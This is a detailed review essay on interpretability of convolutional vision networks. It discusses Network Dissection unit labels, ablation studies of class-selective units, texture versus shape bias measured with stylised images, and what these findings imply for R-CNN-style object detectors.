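Some networks learn without human labels, from tasks such as restoring colour to a grey photograph, solving a jigsaw made from an image, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Bau and colleagues dissected several of these and found many texture units but relatively few object units. They suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires. The network trained on grey images had almost no colour units, and textures may be enough to guess the missing colours. The sound network did develop some object units, perhaps because people and cars make characteristic sounds.

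Smaller changes, such as removing dropout, also affect what units respond to. Dropout switches off random units during training so that a network can't rely too heavily on any of them. A Places network trained without it had more texture units and fewer object units, although its accuracy was only 0.8 points lower. The convolutional design therefore doesn't by itself determine the balance between texture and object units. All these comparisons use the algorithm's texture labels, but errors in those labels should affect each network similarly.

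Bau and colleagues checked snapshots of the Places network during training for units that learn a texture first and an object later, such as a fur unit that becomes a dog unit. They saw no sign that fifth-layer units went through a texture or material stage before detecting objects or parts. Object and part units began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each.

Zhou and colleagues did follow two individual units that changed, though, from matching "road" to matching "car" and "airplane". Broden lists road as an object, so neither change counts as a move from texture to object. But tarmac is a texture in the ordinary sense, and a unit that responds to grey, grainy surfaces would match "road" well. The finding holds for Broden's 47 textures but is less secure for surfaces in general.

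### Do the labels survive other tests?

Gale and colleagues took 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" and ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses, through the units' networks. For every unit, fewer than 60 of the 100 photographs that activated it most showed buses.

The best unit for buses in VGG-16 had 53 photographs of buses among the 100 that activated it most. Only 0.3 per cent of all the photographs showed buses, so this is nearly 180 times the number expected by chance, and strong evidence that the unit's response is related to buses. But the unit is a poor bus detector, because it responded to 49 per cent of the photographs without buses as well as 99 per cent of those with them.

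Other units did much worse. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, 8 of the 25 "bus" units, including the one with the highest IoU for buses in that layer, had no buses among their top 100. Perhaps these units respond to something that overlaps with buses in Broden's photographs, such as rows of large windows, but is common on other things in ImageNet. If so, the label depends on the test images as much as on the unit.

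Gale and colleagues also generated synthetic images for all 256 fifth-layer units of the ImageNet AlexNet and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the participants said yes for only 4.3 per cent of the units, or about 11. Network Dissection finds 49 object units in the same layer of the same architecture. Different measures can give different results even for a single unit. Participants saw dogs in the synthetic images for unit 183, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class that activated it most on average was "monitor".

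Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects to the scores. Bau and colleagues display units with an IoU of about 0.3 at best, and they give no reason for their threshold of 0.04. He adds that many units can match one concept, with up to 37 units matching "airplane" in a ResNet.

Low scores partly result from the limit described above, since a perfect unit for a concept that covers 5 per cent of the pixels would still score only 0.10. A unit may also respond to something narrower than its label. Zhou and colleagues' 2014 study found six lamp units, each for a different kind of lamp, and any of them would miss most of the pixels labelled "lamp". Bau and colleagues report that changing the minimum score required for a label changes the number of labelled units but not the ranking of networks. This supports comparisons between networks, but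 any count of how many of 256 units respond to objects still depends on the minimum chosen.

Freiesleben's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that a unit represents a concept only if it responds to the concept and removing the unit impairs what the network does with that concept. Network Dissection tests only whether the unit responds, and testing the second condition requires ablation.

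### Newer ways to label units

Several later methods drop the rule that each unit gets one label from a fixed list. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes one that searches for logical combinations such as "cat OR dog", and another that gives each concept a weight, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Either could record both concepts that R-CNN's second unit responds to. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) also replaces Broden's outlines with those of a segmentation model, which marks the area that matches a written description. If such a model can outline the spotted part of a dress, textures on objects would then count towards a texture unit's score. The method also matches concepts to a chosen range of activations, so it can include weaker ones.

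Other methods, such as CLIP-Dissect, need no outlines. CLIP-Dissect relies on CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. It takes a list of words and a set of unlabelled images, scores every word against every image, and gives each unit the word whose scores best match its activations (*From Colors to Classes*, 2025). It treats textures and objects the same way because it judges both on whole images. The drawback is that it ignores where in an image a unit fires, so a unit that fires on the dots of a dress could easily get the label "dress". Of the vision studies whose scoring Oikarinen and colleagues tabulate, only Network Dissection and two of its descendants compare individual pixels.

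Knowing where a concept appears in an image seems to make unit labels more reliable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) labelled the units of a ResNet-50 once for each of 100 random resamples of the images. Network Dissection's labels changed less than CLIP-Dissect's, which included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". The paper suggests that location information is the reason. If so, the advantage should be smaller for textures, since Broden does not outline them.

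The broad pattern across layers doesn't depend on Broden. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) grouped the units of a newer ResNet-50 with a different labelling method and again found that textures dominate the earlier layers and higher-level concepts the later ones. More than 146 of the 2,048 units in one layer got the label "dog", but such a label can't show whether a unit responds to dogs or to fur. Contrasting examples are the right kind of evidence for this problem, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) examines whether a vision-language model writes better labels for ResNet units when it also sees them.

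### From classifiers to detectors

All of these networks were trained for classification or other tasks, not detection. The ImageNet results are most relevant to R-CNN, which was pre-trained on ImageNet, but how well they carry over depends on how much fine-tuning changes individual units.

Zhou and colleagues studied a different change of task by fine-tuning the ImageNet network on Places and comparing the labels of the 256 fifth-layer units before and after. The label stayed the same for 139 units. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object, while 8 showed no clear pattern. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and matched "white" and "crystalline" partway through fine-tuning.

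A unit that can switch from dogs to waterfalls was probably never detecting dogs as such. It may have been responding to bright, streaky areas, which were mostly on dogs in one set of photographs and in waterfalls in the other. Some last-layer units labelled as object detectors may also be responding to a texture or colour.

R-CNN's fine-tuning was gentler, with a low learning rate and far fewer images, and most of the VOC classes have closely related classes in ImageNet, so I expect fewer than 117 units would change their labels. But R-CNN's network receives warped regions, whereas Network Dissection uses whole images, and a unit's strongest responses may differ between the two. Some researchers have applied Network Dissection directly to detectors, which is possible because the method requires only a network's activation maps.

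## Removing units: does a selective unit matter more?

Most ablation studies of whether selective units matter more have used classifiers, but one early study began with R-CNN.

### Deleting channels from a detector

*Do More Drops in Pool5 Feature Maps for Better Object Detection* (Shen and Xue, 2014) builds on R-CNN's idea that pool5 channels represent shapes, textures and materials. If they do, some channels should be useless or misleading for a given class, and a classifier might do better without them.

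They built a detector much like R-CNN. For each channel and training example, they computed the kurtosis of the 36 activations, which is high when a few values are far from the rest. They removed a channel, by setting it to zero, if its kurtosis varied a lot within a class or its average kurtosis differed little between classes. They then passed the result through the fully connected layers and trained the SVMs on the output.

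| Features used to train the SVMs | VOC 2007 mAP |
|---|---|
| Chosen channels set to zero | 59.8 |
| Random values set to zero | 58.8 |
| Chosen channels set to zero, plus the original features | 60.1 |
| R-CNN | 58.5 |

(R-CNN scores more here than the 54.2 in its layer comparison because this version also adjusts the position of each box. So does Shen and Xue's detector.)

R-CNN's 1.3-point improvement between the first and last rows may not come from removing channels, because the two rows use different networks. Shen and Xue fine-tuned theirs on VOC 2012, which has 11,540 training images to VOC 2007's 5,011, and added every proposed region that overlapped an object with an IoU above 0.6. The extra data could easily account for the 1.3 points, since Agrawal and colleagues gained about five points when they roughly tripled their training boxes. To isolate the effect of removing channels,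 the comparison would need a baseline it lacks, Shen and Xue's own network with nothing removed.

The random row is a better comparison because it uses the same network. Removing chosen channels scores 1.0 point higher than random removal and does better in 16 of the 20 classes, so the difference is probably real. But Shen and Xue's random version zeroed scattered single values instead of whole channels, so some of the difference may come from removing whole channels rather than from which channels were chosen.

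They also describe removing channels only from the features used to train the SVMs. If the test regions kept all their channels, the experiment is weak evidence of how a detector performs without the removed ones. The removal would be more like adding altered copies to the training data, and the best score did come from training on edited and original features together.

The chosen channels may also be selective. Kurtosis stays the same if every activation doubles, so a channel that fires twice as strongly on dogs as on anything else could still count as one that doesn't distinguish classes. Shen and Xue show pictures for some of the channels they removed but don't count how many responded to textures, materials or objects.

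### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested directly whether selective units matter more. They scored each unit on the same kind of index as Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit, comparing the class that excites the unit most with all the others:

selectivity = (μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>−max</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>−max</sub>)

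Each μ is an average activation. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and one that fires for a single class scores 1.

They then set each unit to zero across its whole map and measured how much the network's test loss rose. Loss is a measure of error that also reflects how confident the network was. If selective units mattered more, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss would be clearly positive. It was 0.095 in a small network without convolutions that classifies handwritten digits, and −0.428 in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

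The correlation of −0.428 pools all the layers. Selectivity rises with depth, and removing a unit does more damage in early layers, so the pooled correlation could be negative even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, nearly all of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. R-CNN's units are in the last convolutional layer, so the result that applies to them is that class selectivity does not predict a unit's importance.

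Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, a measure that also captures a unit's information about several classes. They also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. As they removed more units at random, performance fell less in the five networks that had generalised best than in the five that had generalised worst. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, made networks more robust to such removals and their units less selective.

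They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying units through the images that activate them most could be misleading. They add that they measured selectivity only for classes, not for features, so a unit for wheels or dots would score as poorly on their index as in Agrawal and colleagues' tests.

### Losses in single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a specialised unit. They removed units one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet18 classifiers and recorded the drop in accuracy for each class.

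One fifth-layer unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. These two classes account for roughly half of the overall loss, since an average of 0.2 points over 365 classes totals 73 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the layer's 256 units, removal lowered accuracy by more than 10 points in at least one class, though removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

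The largest of 365 class losses tends to be large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random mixtures of channels, using the kind of rotation used as a control for Network Dissection. Removing a random mixture hurt the worst-hit class less than removing a unit did, so chance can't fully explain the damage from removing a unit.

They also confirmed the earlier finding, since removing units with high class selectivity reduced overall accuracy less, though it reduced accuracy more on the worst-hit class. How well a unit matched a Network Dissection concept also predicted the drop in the worst-hit class, but less strongly.

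Next, they tried to predict which class would suffer most from the loss of a unit. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks and tested it on two others. It was right 38.7 per cent of the time when it used each unit's match with the Network Dissection concepts, and 38.1 per cent when it used class selectivity. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3 per cent of the time. What a unit responds to therefore helps predict what the network uses it for, although the classifier was still wrong more often than right. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights, which can be calculated without any images, also predicted both the overall damage and the damage to the worst-hit class.

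Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, show how the two findings fit together. They deleted units from the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43, and deleting some selective units improved performance. For 597 units of this kind, deletion typically made performance worse for the unit's own category but very slightly better for the other 999, which is why such a unit looks harmful on average.

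Kanda and colleagues also kept 1000 units in a layer and varied the mix of selective and unselective ones. Accuracy was highest when the layer had both kinds and lower when it had only one. But they counted units as "unselective" if their selectivity index was below the median, and in AlexNet's first fully connected layer the median was 0.90. A unit with that index responds on average 19 times as strongly to its best category as to the others. Some of the "unselective" units would therefore count as selective in most other studies.

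They also found the negative correlation in nearly all of AlexNet's convolutional layers, but not in the fifth. This agrees with what Morcos and colleagues found in later layers.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which loss to count. A detector's mAP can also hide such losses, but less thoroughly, because VOC has only 20 classes. A 23-point drop in one class would lower mAP by 1.15 points, which is more than the difference between Shen and Xue's chosen and random removals.

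### The units behind a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene classes. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images, then measured the effect of removing groups on separate validation images. Using separate images keeps units that seemed important by chance from inflating the result.

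The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives accuracy in telling ski resorts from all other scenes (chance is 50 per cent) and in choosing among all 365 classes (chance is 0.27 per cent).

| Units set to zero | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
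| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Ski resorts are typical. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The contrast is sharper than in Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' detector, where nine units preserved 58 per cent of the score, but the task is also easier. A network with only 20 units left can still tell a ski resort from most other things, even though it can hardly sort scenes at all.

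Removing 20 random units would be a useful comparison. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison in their AlexNet. Removing the five most damaging units for a class lowered its accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made a negligible difference.

The units that were important to the most classes tended to match a concept better than those that mattered to one class or none. This helps explain why class selectivity is a poor guide to importance. A tree unit is useful for recognizing ski resorts, parks and forests, so it isn't selective for any one scene, but it may be very selective for trees.

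Bau and colleagues also studied which units matter without setting any to zero. They altered photographs imperceptibly so that the network misclassified them, for example labeling a ski resort as a bedroom. Across 1000 images, the units whose peak activations changed most were those that the removal experiments had ranked as important for the original class or the wrong one.

### What to put in a unit's place

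Researchers remove a unit by replacing its activation with zero, its average activation (mean ablation), or its activation on another, randomly chosen input (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

The value used to replace a removed unit can change the result. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing units with their averages did significantly more damage than replacing them with zeros. But *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeros do more damage in language models.

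A likely reason is that units in these convolutional networks are often zero, whereas fixing a dog unit at its average adds a faint sign of a dog to every image. In a language model, by contrast, components add their outputs to a shared running total, and later components may rely on a contribution that is never zero.

An average can also leak information. *FlyHack* (2026) looked for small sets of connections that could reproduce the behaviour of a model of the fly's visual system with all other connections removed. When it replaced the other connections with zeros, no set of up to 60 connections, built up one at a time, was enough in any of ten models. When it replaced them with averages taken over the same stimulus, a median of 4.5 connections seemed to be enough in 16 of 20 cases. But only three of those sets contained any path from the model's light receptors to its output, because the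 averages themselves had carried information about the stimulus.

Conversely, removing units may do damage merely because it changes the activations a lot. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in a vision model by comparing each removal with random changes of the same size in the same place. A control like this would show whether keeping only 20 of 512 units lowers accuracy because information is lost or because later layers receive unfamiliar input.

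### Redundancy and compensation

When units are redundant, as the 15 dog units in an ImageNet network might be, removing a group can do far more damage than removing any one member. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed attention heads, which move information between parts of the input, from models that combine vision and language. In one model, removing a group of 21 heads changed the answer in some examples, and in 85.5 per cent of those, removing any single head from the group did not. In another model, the figure was only 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect. Redundancy therefore has to be measured for each network.

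The number of units removed at once also affects the dispute about selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study by Amjad and colleagues in which removing units one at a time gave results that agreed with Morcos and colleagues, but removing several together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

Bau and colleagues saw redundancy directly in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in the walls and windows behind the missing trees. The removed units help to produce trees, but other units must produce the trees that remain.

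How much a single unit matters depends partly on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with a random half of the fifth layer's channels switched off in each training batch. Removing any one of these channels afterwards did much less damage to the worst-hit class, because the information about each class was spread over many channels. Fewer of the channels matched a concept, and single units in the fourth layer became more important. Two detectors with the same accuracy could therefore differ in how much a fifth-layer unit matters.

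A network can also compensate for a removed part immediately, without retraining. In language models, later components often partly restore the output after researchers delete an earlier one, which makes the deleted component look less important than it is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that the later components already oppose the earlier one in the intact model, and that deleting it ends this opposition rather than triggering a reaction to the damage. *Size-Matched Nulls* also reports compensation in its vision model, and finds that it depends on what the removed part had computed rather than on the size of the change.

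A large effect is therefore much easier to interpret than a small one. If removing a bed unit lowers the score for youth hostels by 23 points, the trained network depends on that unit to recognise them, at least when the unit's output is replaced with zero. If removing it has no effect, other units may also carry the bed information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports an extreme example from a language model. Removing a readable unit barely changed the predictions, but removing the same information from all the units that shared it increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size.

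### Training networks with less selective units

Removal also can't tell us whether a network had to learn selective units in the first place. It shows only what happens when a unit disappears from a network that learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the selectivity during training, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

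loss = classification error − α μ<sub>SI</sub>

Here μ<sub>SI</sub> is the units' selectivity index, averaged first within each convolutional layer and then across layers. A negative α penalizes selectivity, so training reduces it, while a positive α encourages it. The table gives results for negative values of α.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | up from 51.57% to 53.60% |
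| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | down by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | down by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity significantly reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, even at the smallest α tested. At the largest α, accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

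Penalising selectivity in single units could shift it into combinations of units, which the index doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by searching for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as they increased the penalty, so the selectivity had not simply shifted into combinations. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, the ones most like R-CNN's pool5, so a good deal of class selectivity seems to have survived in combinations there.

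These results show that a classifier trained without strongly class-selective units doesn't need them. An ordinary network may still use the ones it has, and the losses for youth hostels and ski resorts are good evidence that it does. The two-point gain may also have little to do with selectivity itself, since many constraints on training improve accuracy on small collections of images.

According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), class selectivity is important for learning during the first few passes through the training data. Selective units may therefore help a network learn even if the finished network could work with fewer of them.

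### Texture units against object units

None of these experiments sorts units into texture and object detectors before removing them. The closest evidence is Bau and colleagues' list of the four units that matter most for ski resorts. Two of them, the snow and tree units, could be responding to surfaces, since snow is a material with a texture and a unit might detect trees by their foliage.

*Shape or Texture* (2021) makes a more deliberate comparison, though between texture and shape, and in a classifier. The study ranked the units in the last layer of a ResNet-50 by how much information they shared with the shape or the texture of an image. A third group, the residual units, carried other information such as colour or lighting. A simple add-on then used the layer's output to assign a class to each pixel of VOC photographs. With every unit in place, its IoU averaged over classes was 50.9.

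| Units set to zero | 100 removed | 200 removed | 300 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most shape-specific | 46.4 | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| Most texture-specific | 44.7 | 39.7 | 37.6 |
| Residual | 46.7 | 44.2 | 40.0 |

Removing texture units did slightly more damage than removing shape units, but the difference was only 0.4 points when 300 units were removed. The paper concludes that shape and texture are the two most important kinds of information, because removing residual units did less damage. That holds in this table, but when the add-on only had to separate objects from background, removing 300 residual units lowered the score to 62.9, while removing 300 texture units lowered it to 66.3.

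Removing the same number of shape and texture units may not be a fair comparison either. By one estimate in the paper, the layer has 349 shape units and 692 texture units, so removing 300 of each takes out most of the shape units but less than half of the texture units. The remaining texture units could partly make up for the loss.

The relative importance of shape and texture units depends on the training images. In a network trained on images whose original textures had been replaced, removing 300 shape units lowered the score from 53.7 to 25.8, and removing 300 texture units lowered it to 27.9. The study also ran the reverse test, keeping only the most specific units and retraining the add-on. Texture units gave better results than shape units in the ordinary network, but worse results in the one trained on altered textures.

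Shape is not the same as a semantic concept. A unit that responds to fur would count as a texture unit here even if the network uses it mainly to recognise dogs. But the study does not support the idea that a classifier's texture units are less important than the rest.

But not every unit that responds to a texture-like pattern is useful. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons selective for speckle, a grainy pattern of noise, in a network that reconstructs images. The neurons tracked the noise closely, but restoring only these neurons did not improve the reconstruction.

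## Swapping textures and shapes: what the whole network relies on

A unit that fires on dogs may be responding only to their fur. Removing the unit would lower the score for dogs either way, so to distinguish the two cases, researchers have to make images in which the shape and texture belong to different classes. They have mostly used such images to study a network's final output, and less often its units.

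### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and Michaelis began by removing texture from images. People and four ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, recognised almost all of a set of objects on white backgrounds, in colour or in grey. When the objects became black silhouettes, the networks did much worse than people, and the gap was wider for line drawings of the edges. But the networks were trained on photographs and had never seen images like these, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture.

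The main experiment therefore keeps both cues but makes them conflict. It uses style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the local patterns of another while preserving its main contours. A cat repainted with elephant skin still has a cat's outline, ears and eyes. Geirhos and Michaelis combined 160 objects with 48 textures from the same 16 categories. For things without a distinctive surface, such as bottles, the "texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. All four networks had classified every original image correctly. Of the 1280 combinations, 80 paired a shape with a texture from its own category, which left 1200 in which the cues conflicted.

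The score is

shape bias = N<sub>shape</sub> / (N<sub>shape</sub> + N<sub>texture</sub>)

where N<sub>shape</sub> is the number of images that a person or network assigns to the category of the shape, and N<sub>texture</sub> is the number assigned to the category of the texture. Images assigned to any other category don't count. If a network chose the shape for 200 images, the texture for 600 and something else for 400, its shape bias would be 25 per cent, although it had chosen the texture only half the time.

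| Who classified the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

AlexNet, the network inside R-CNN, relies on texture and shape more evenly than the other three networks do. The popular summary of this study, that convolutional networks rely on texture, therefore describes AlexNet less well than it describes the later networks.

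Geirhos and Michaelis also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, in which they had repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the category in these images, and the network's shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent. A convolutional network can therefore learn to rely on shape if its training images require it. Ordinary ImageNet photographs don't seem to require it, since BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches 9 pixels square, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of them, but for only 10 per cent of the stylised ones.

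### A detector with a stylised backbone

A detector has to find an object's edges to draw a box around it, so features that represent shape might help. Geirhos and Michaelis tested this with Faster R-CNN, a successor to R-CNN that proposes its own regions. They changed only the images used to train its backbone, the ResNet-50 that supplies its features. They report detection scores as mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on VOC 2007 and on COCO, a larger detection benchmark.

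| Images used to train the backbone | ImageNet accuracy | VOC mAP | COCO mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 | 52.3 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 70.6 | 51.9 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 53.8 |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.7% | 75.1 | 55.2 |

The last backbone beats the ordinary one by 4.4 points on VOC and 2.9 on COCO. Geirhos and Michaelis think this fits the idea that shape is more useful than texture for detection, since boxes follow an object's outline.

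I doubt that shape bias is what helps, because the backbone in the second row had a shape bias of 81 per cent, yet its detector was no better than the ordinary one. Shape bias might have made up for the backbone's classification accuracy, which was 16 points lower, but so might the detector's later training on ordinary photographs, which may have restored some of the texture features that the backbone had lost.

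The backbones also differed in their amount of training. The third learned from twice as many images as ImageNet contains, and the fourth had that training plus another 60 passes through ImageNet. The comparison needs a backbone with the same amount of extra training on ordinary photographs. Stylised images may also help just by adding variety. *Shape or Texture* and later papers treat stylised images as a way to change what a network relies on, but *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* cites evidence that these images can make a network more robust without shape bias contributing.

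Stylised images do seem to make detectors more robust. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, found that standard detectors lose much of their accuracy on corrupted images. A results table on the website HyperAI, HyperAI's *Robust Object Detection On Coco*, lists their Faster R-CNN at 18.2 AP on corrupted COCO images, or 50.2 per cent of its score on clean ones. With stylised training data, it scored 20.4 AP, or 58.9 per cent. Dividing one figure by the other gives scores on clean images of about 36.3 and 34.6, so the extra robustness seems to have cost a little accuracy on ordinary photographs. (This AP is an average over stricter IoU thresholds, which is why it is lower than the COCO scores above.)

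Detectors also do worse when an image has the right shapes but unusual surfaces. In *COCO-O*, Mao (2023) collected 6,782 images of sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and bad weather. A Faster R-CNN's score fell by as much as 55.7 per cent on these images. Reliance on texture would explain the drop, but the test doesn't isolate texture, because cartoons also distort shapes and a tattoo of a dog has skin for a background.

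### Estimating how many units encode shape

The removal experiments in *Shape or Texture* depend on scoring each unit for shape, meaning only the object's outline, and for texture. The study restyled single-object VOC photographs using five patterns from the collection that also supplies Broden's texture labels. It then formed shape pairs, which show the same photograph in two different patterns, and texture pairs, which show objects of different categories in the same pattern.

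For unit i, let z<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup> and z<sub>i</sub><sup>b</sup> be its activations on the two images of a pair. Their correlation over many pairs is

ρ<sub>i</sub> = Cov(z<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup>, z<sub>i</sub><sup>b</sup>) / √(Var(z<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup>) Var(z<sub>i</sub><sup>b</sup>))

A unit that responds to dots will fire on both images of a texture pair when the pattern is dotted and on neither when it is striped, so its correlation over texture pairs will be high. Its correlation over shape pairs won't be high, because the pattern changes within each pair. A unit that responds to an upright outline should have a high correlation over shape pairs but not over texture pairs.

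The correlation also gives a lower bound on the mutual information, the amount that one activation reveals about the other:

MI ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>)

The bound assumes that a unit's activations follow a bell curve. That is a poor description of AlexNet's fifth layer, where Agrawal and colleagues found that about 72 per cent of activations are zero.

The study scores a whole layer by adding up the correlations of all the layer's units, once for shape and once for texture. A third score, equal to the number of units, represents everything else. A softmax then turns the three scores into shares of the layer by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The table gives the shares for AlexNet.

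| Layer | Texture, ordinary training | Texture, stylised training | Shape, ordinary training | Shape, stylised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 35.0% | 35.3% | 17.0% | 16.6% |
| Convolutional 2 | 27.2% | 27.7% | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Convolutional 3 | 27.0% | 23.2% | 20.6% | 23.9% |
| Convolutional 4 | 25.8% | 21.7% | 21.2% | 25.4% |
| Convolutional 5 | 24.5% | 21.0% | 21.3% | 25.2% |
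| Pooled fifth layer | 23.8% | 20.9% | 21.7% | 25.4% |
| fc6 | 28.7% | 21.9% | 18.8% | 24.5% |
| fc7 | 30.6% | 21.5% | 18.0% | 26.0% |

With ordinary training, texture leads shape by 18 points in the first layer but by only 2 in the pooled fifth layer, which corresponds to R-CNN's pool5. The lead grows again to nearly 13 points in fc7. The layer that Girshick and colleagues visualised is therefore the most balanced between texture and shape. Stylised training hardly affects the first two layers but shifts the later ones towards shape.

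ResNet-50 shows a similar trend without the reversal at the end. Its shape share rises from 12.5 per cent in the first of five stages to 17.0 per cent in the last, while its texture share falls from 42.2 to 33.8 per cent.

These shares are softmax outputs, not counts of units. A softmax never gives zero, so every layer gets some "shape units" and some "texture units" whatever its units do. BagNet-9 can't detect an outline through its 9-pixel window, yet the method assigns it 276 shape units out of 2048, compared with 349 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Raw sums over hundreds of units would put nearly all of the softmax's weight in the third category, so the scores must have been scaled down first. If the study divided them by the number of units, a layer with an average correlation of zero for both cues would get 1/(1 + 1 + e), or 21 per cent, for each. A negative correlation would give less.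 AlexNet's pooled fifth layer is barely above 21 per cent, so I wouldn't conclude from the table that 56 of its 256 units encode shape.

Comparisons between networks are safer. Network Dissection finds 499 units for textures, materials and colours in the last layer of ResNet-50, far fewer than the 692 texture units in this estimate, but both methods find more in the two BagNets with larger windows, of 17 and 33 pixels. (They disagree about BagNet-9.)

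The backbone that improved detection most was trained on both stylised and ordinary images, and then on ordinary ones alone. A ResNet-50 trained the same way has an estimated shape share of 18.4 per cent in its last stage, compared with 17.0 per cent for the ordinary network and 26.2 per cent for the purely stylised one. This training therefore left the balance between shape and texture almost unchanged, which is further reason to look for another explanation of the improvement.

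In a separate experiment, *Shape or Texture* tests what one can recover from each stage of ResNet-50. The network was frozen, and a small add-on was trained either to separate objects from background or to predict the class of every pixel. Scores are IoU averaged over classes.

| Stage | Object or background | Class of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
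| 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 |

The study describes the amount of shape information in the early stages as surprising. But an add-on trained on the last stage of a network with random weights scored 48.0 for separating objects from background, so the scores from the first two stages are weak evidence that those stages learned about shape. A more interesting result is that stage 4 is as good as stage 5 at finding where an object is, but much worse at naming it. A unit's response can therefore follow an object's outline closely while carrying little information about what the object is. Such a unit would be neither a texture unit nor a concept unit.

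On stylised VOC photographs, the ordinary network scored only 8.5 at labelling pixels by class. The network trained on stylised images scored 26.4, so the shapes in these images carry some usable information about class. The ordinary network's last layer seems to depend heavily on texture to assign labels, though the unfamiliar look of the images probably also lowered the score somewhat.

### Fading out the background

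Style transfer changes the texture of the whole picture, including the background, so in the image of the cat with elephant skin, the wall behind the cat has elephant skin too. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, argue that this exaggerates texture and differs from the way psychologists test children. In these tests, a child sees an object with a made-up name, then decides whether the name also fits an object with the same shape or one with the same texture.

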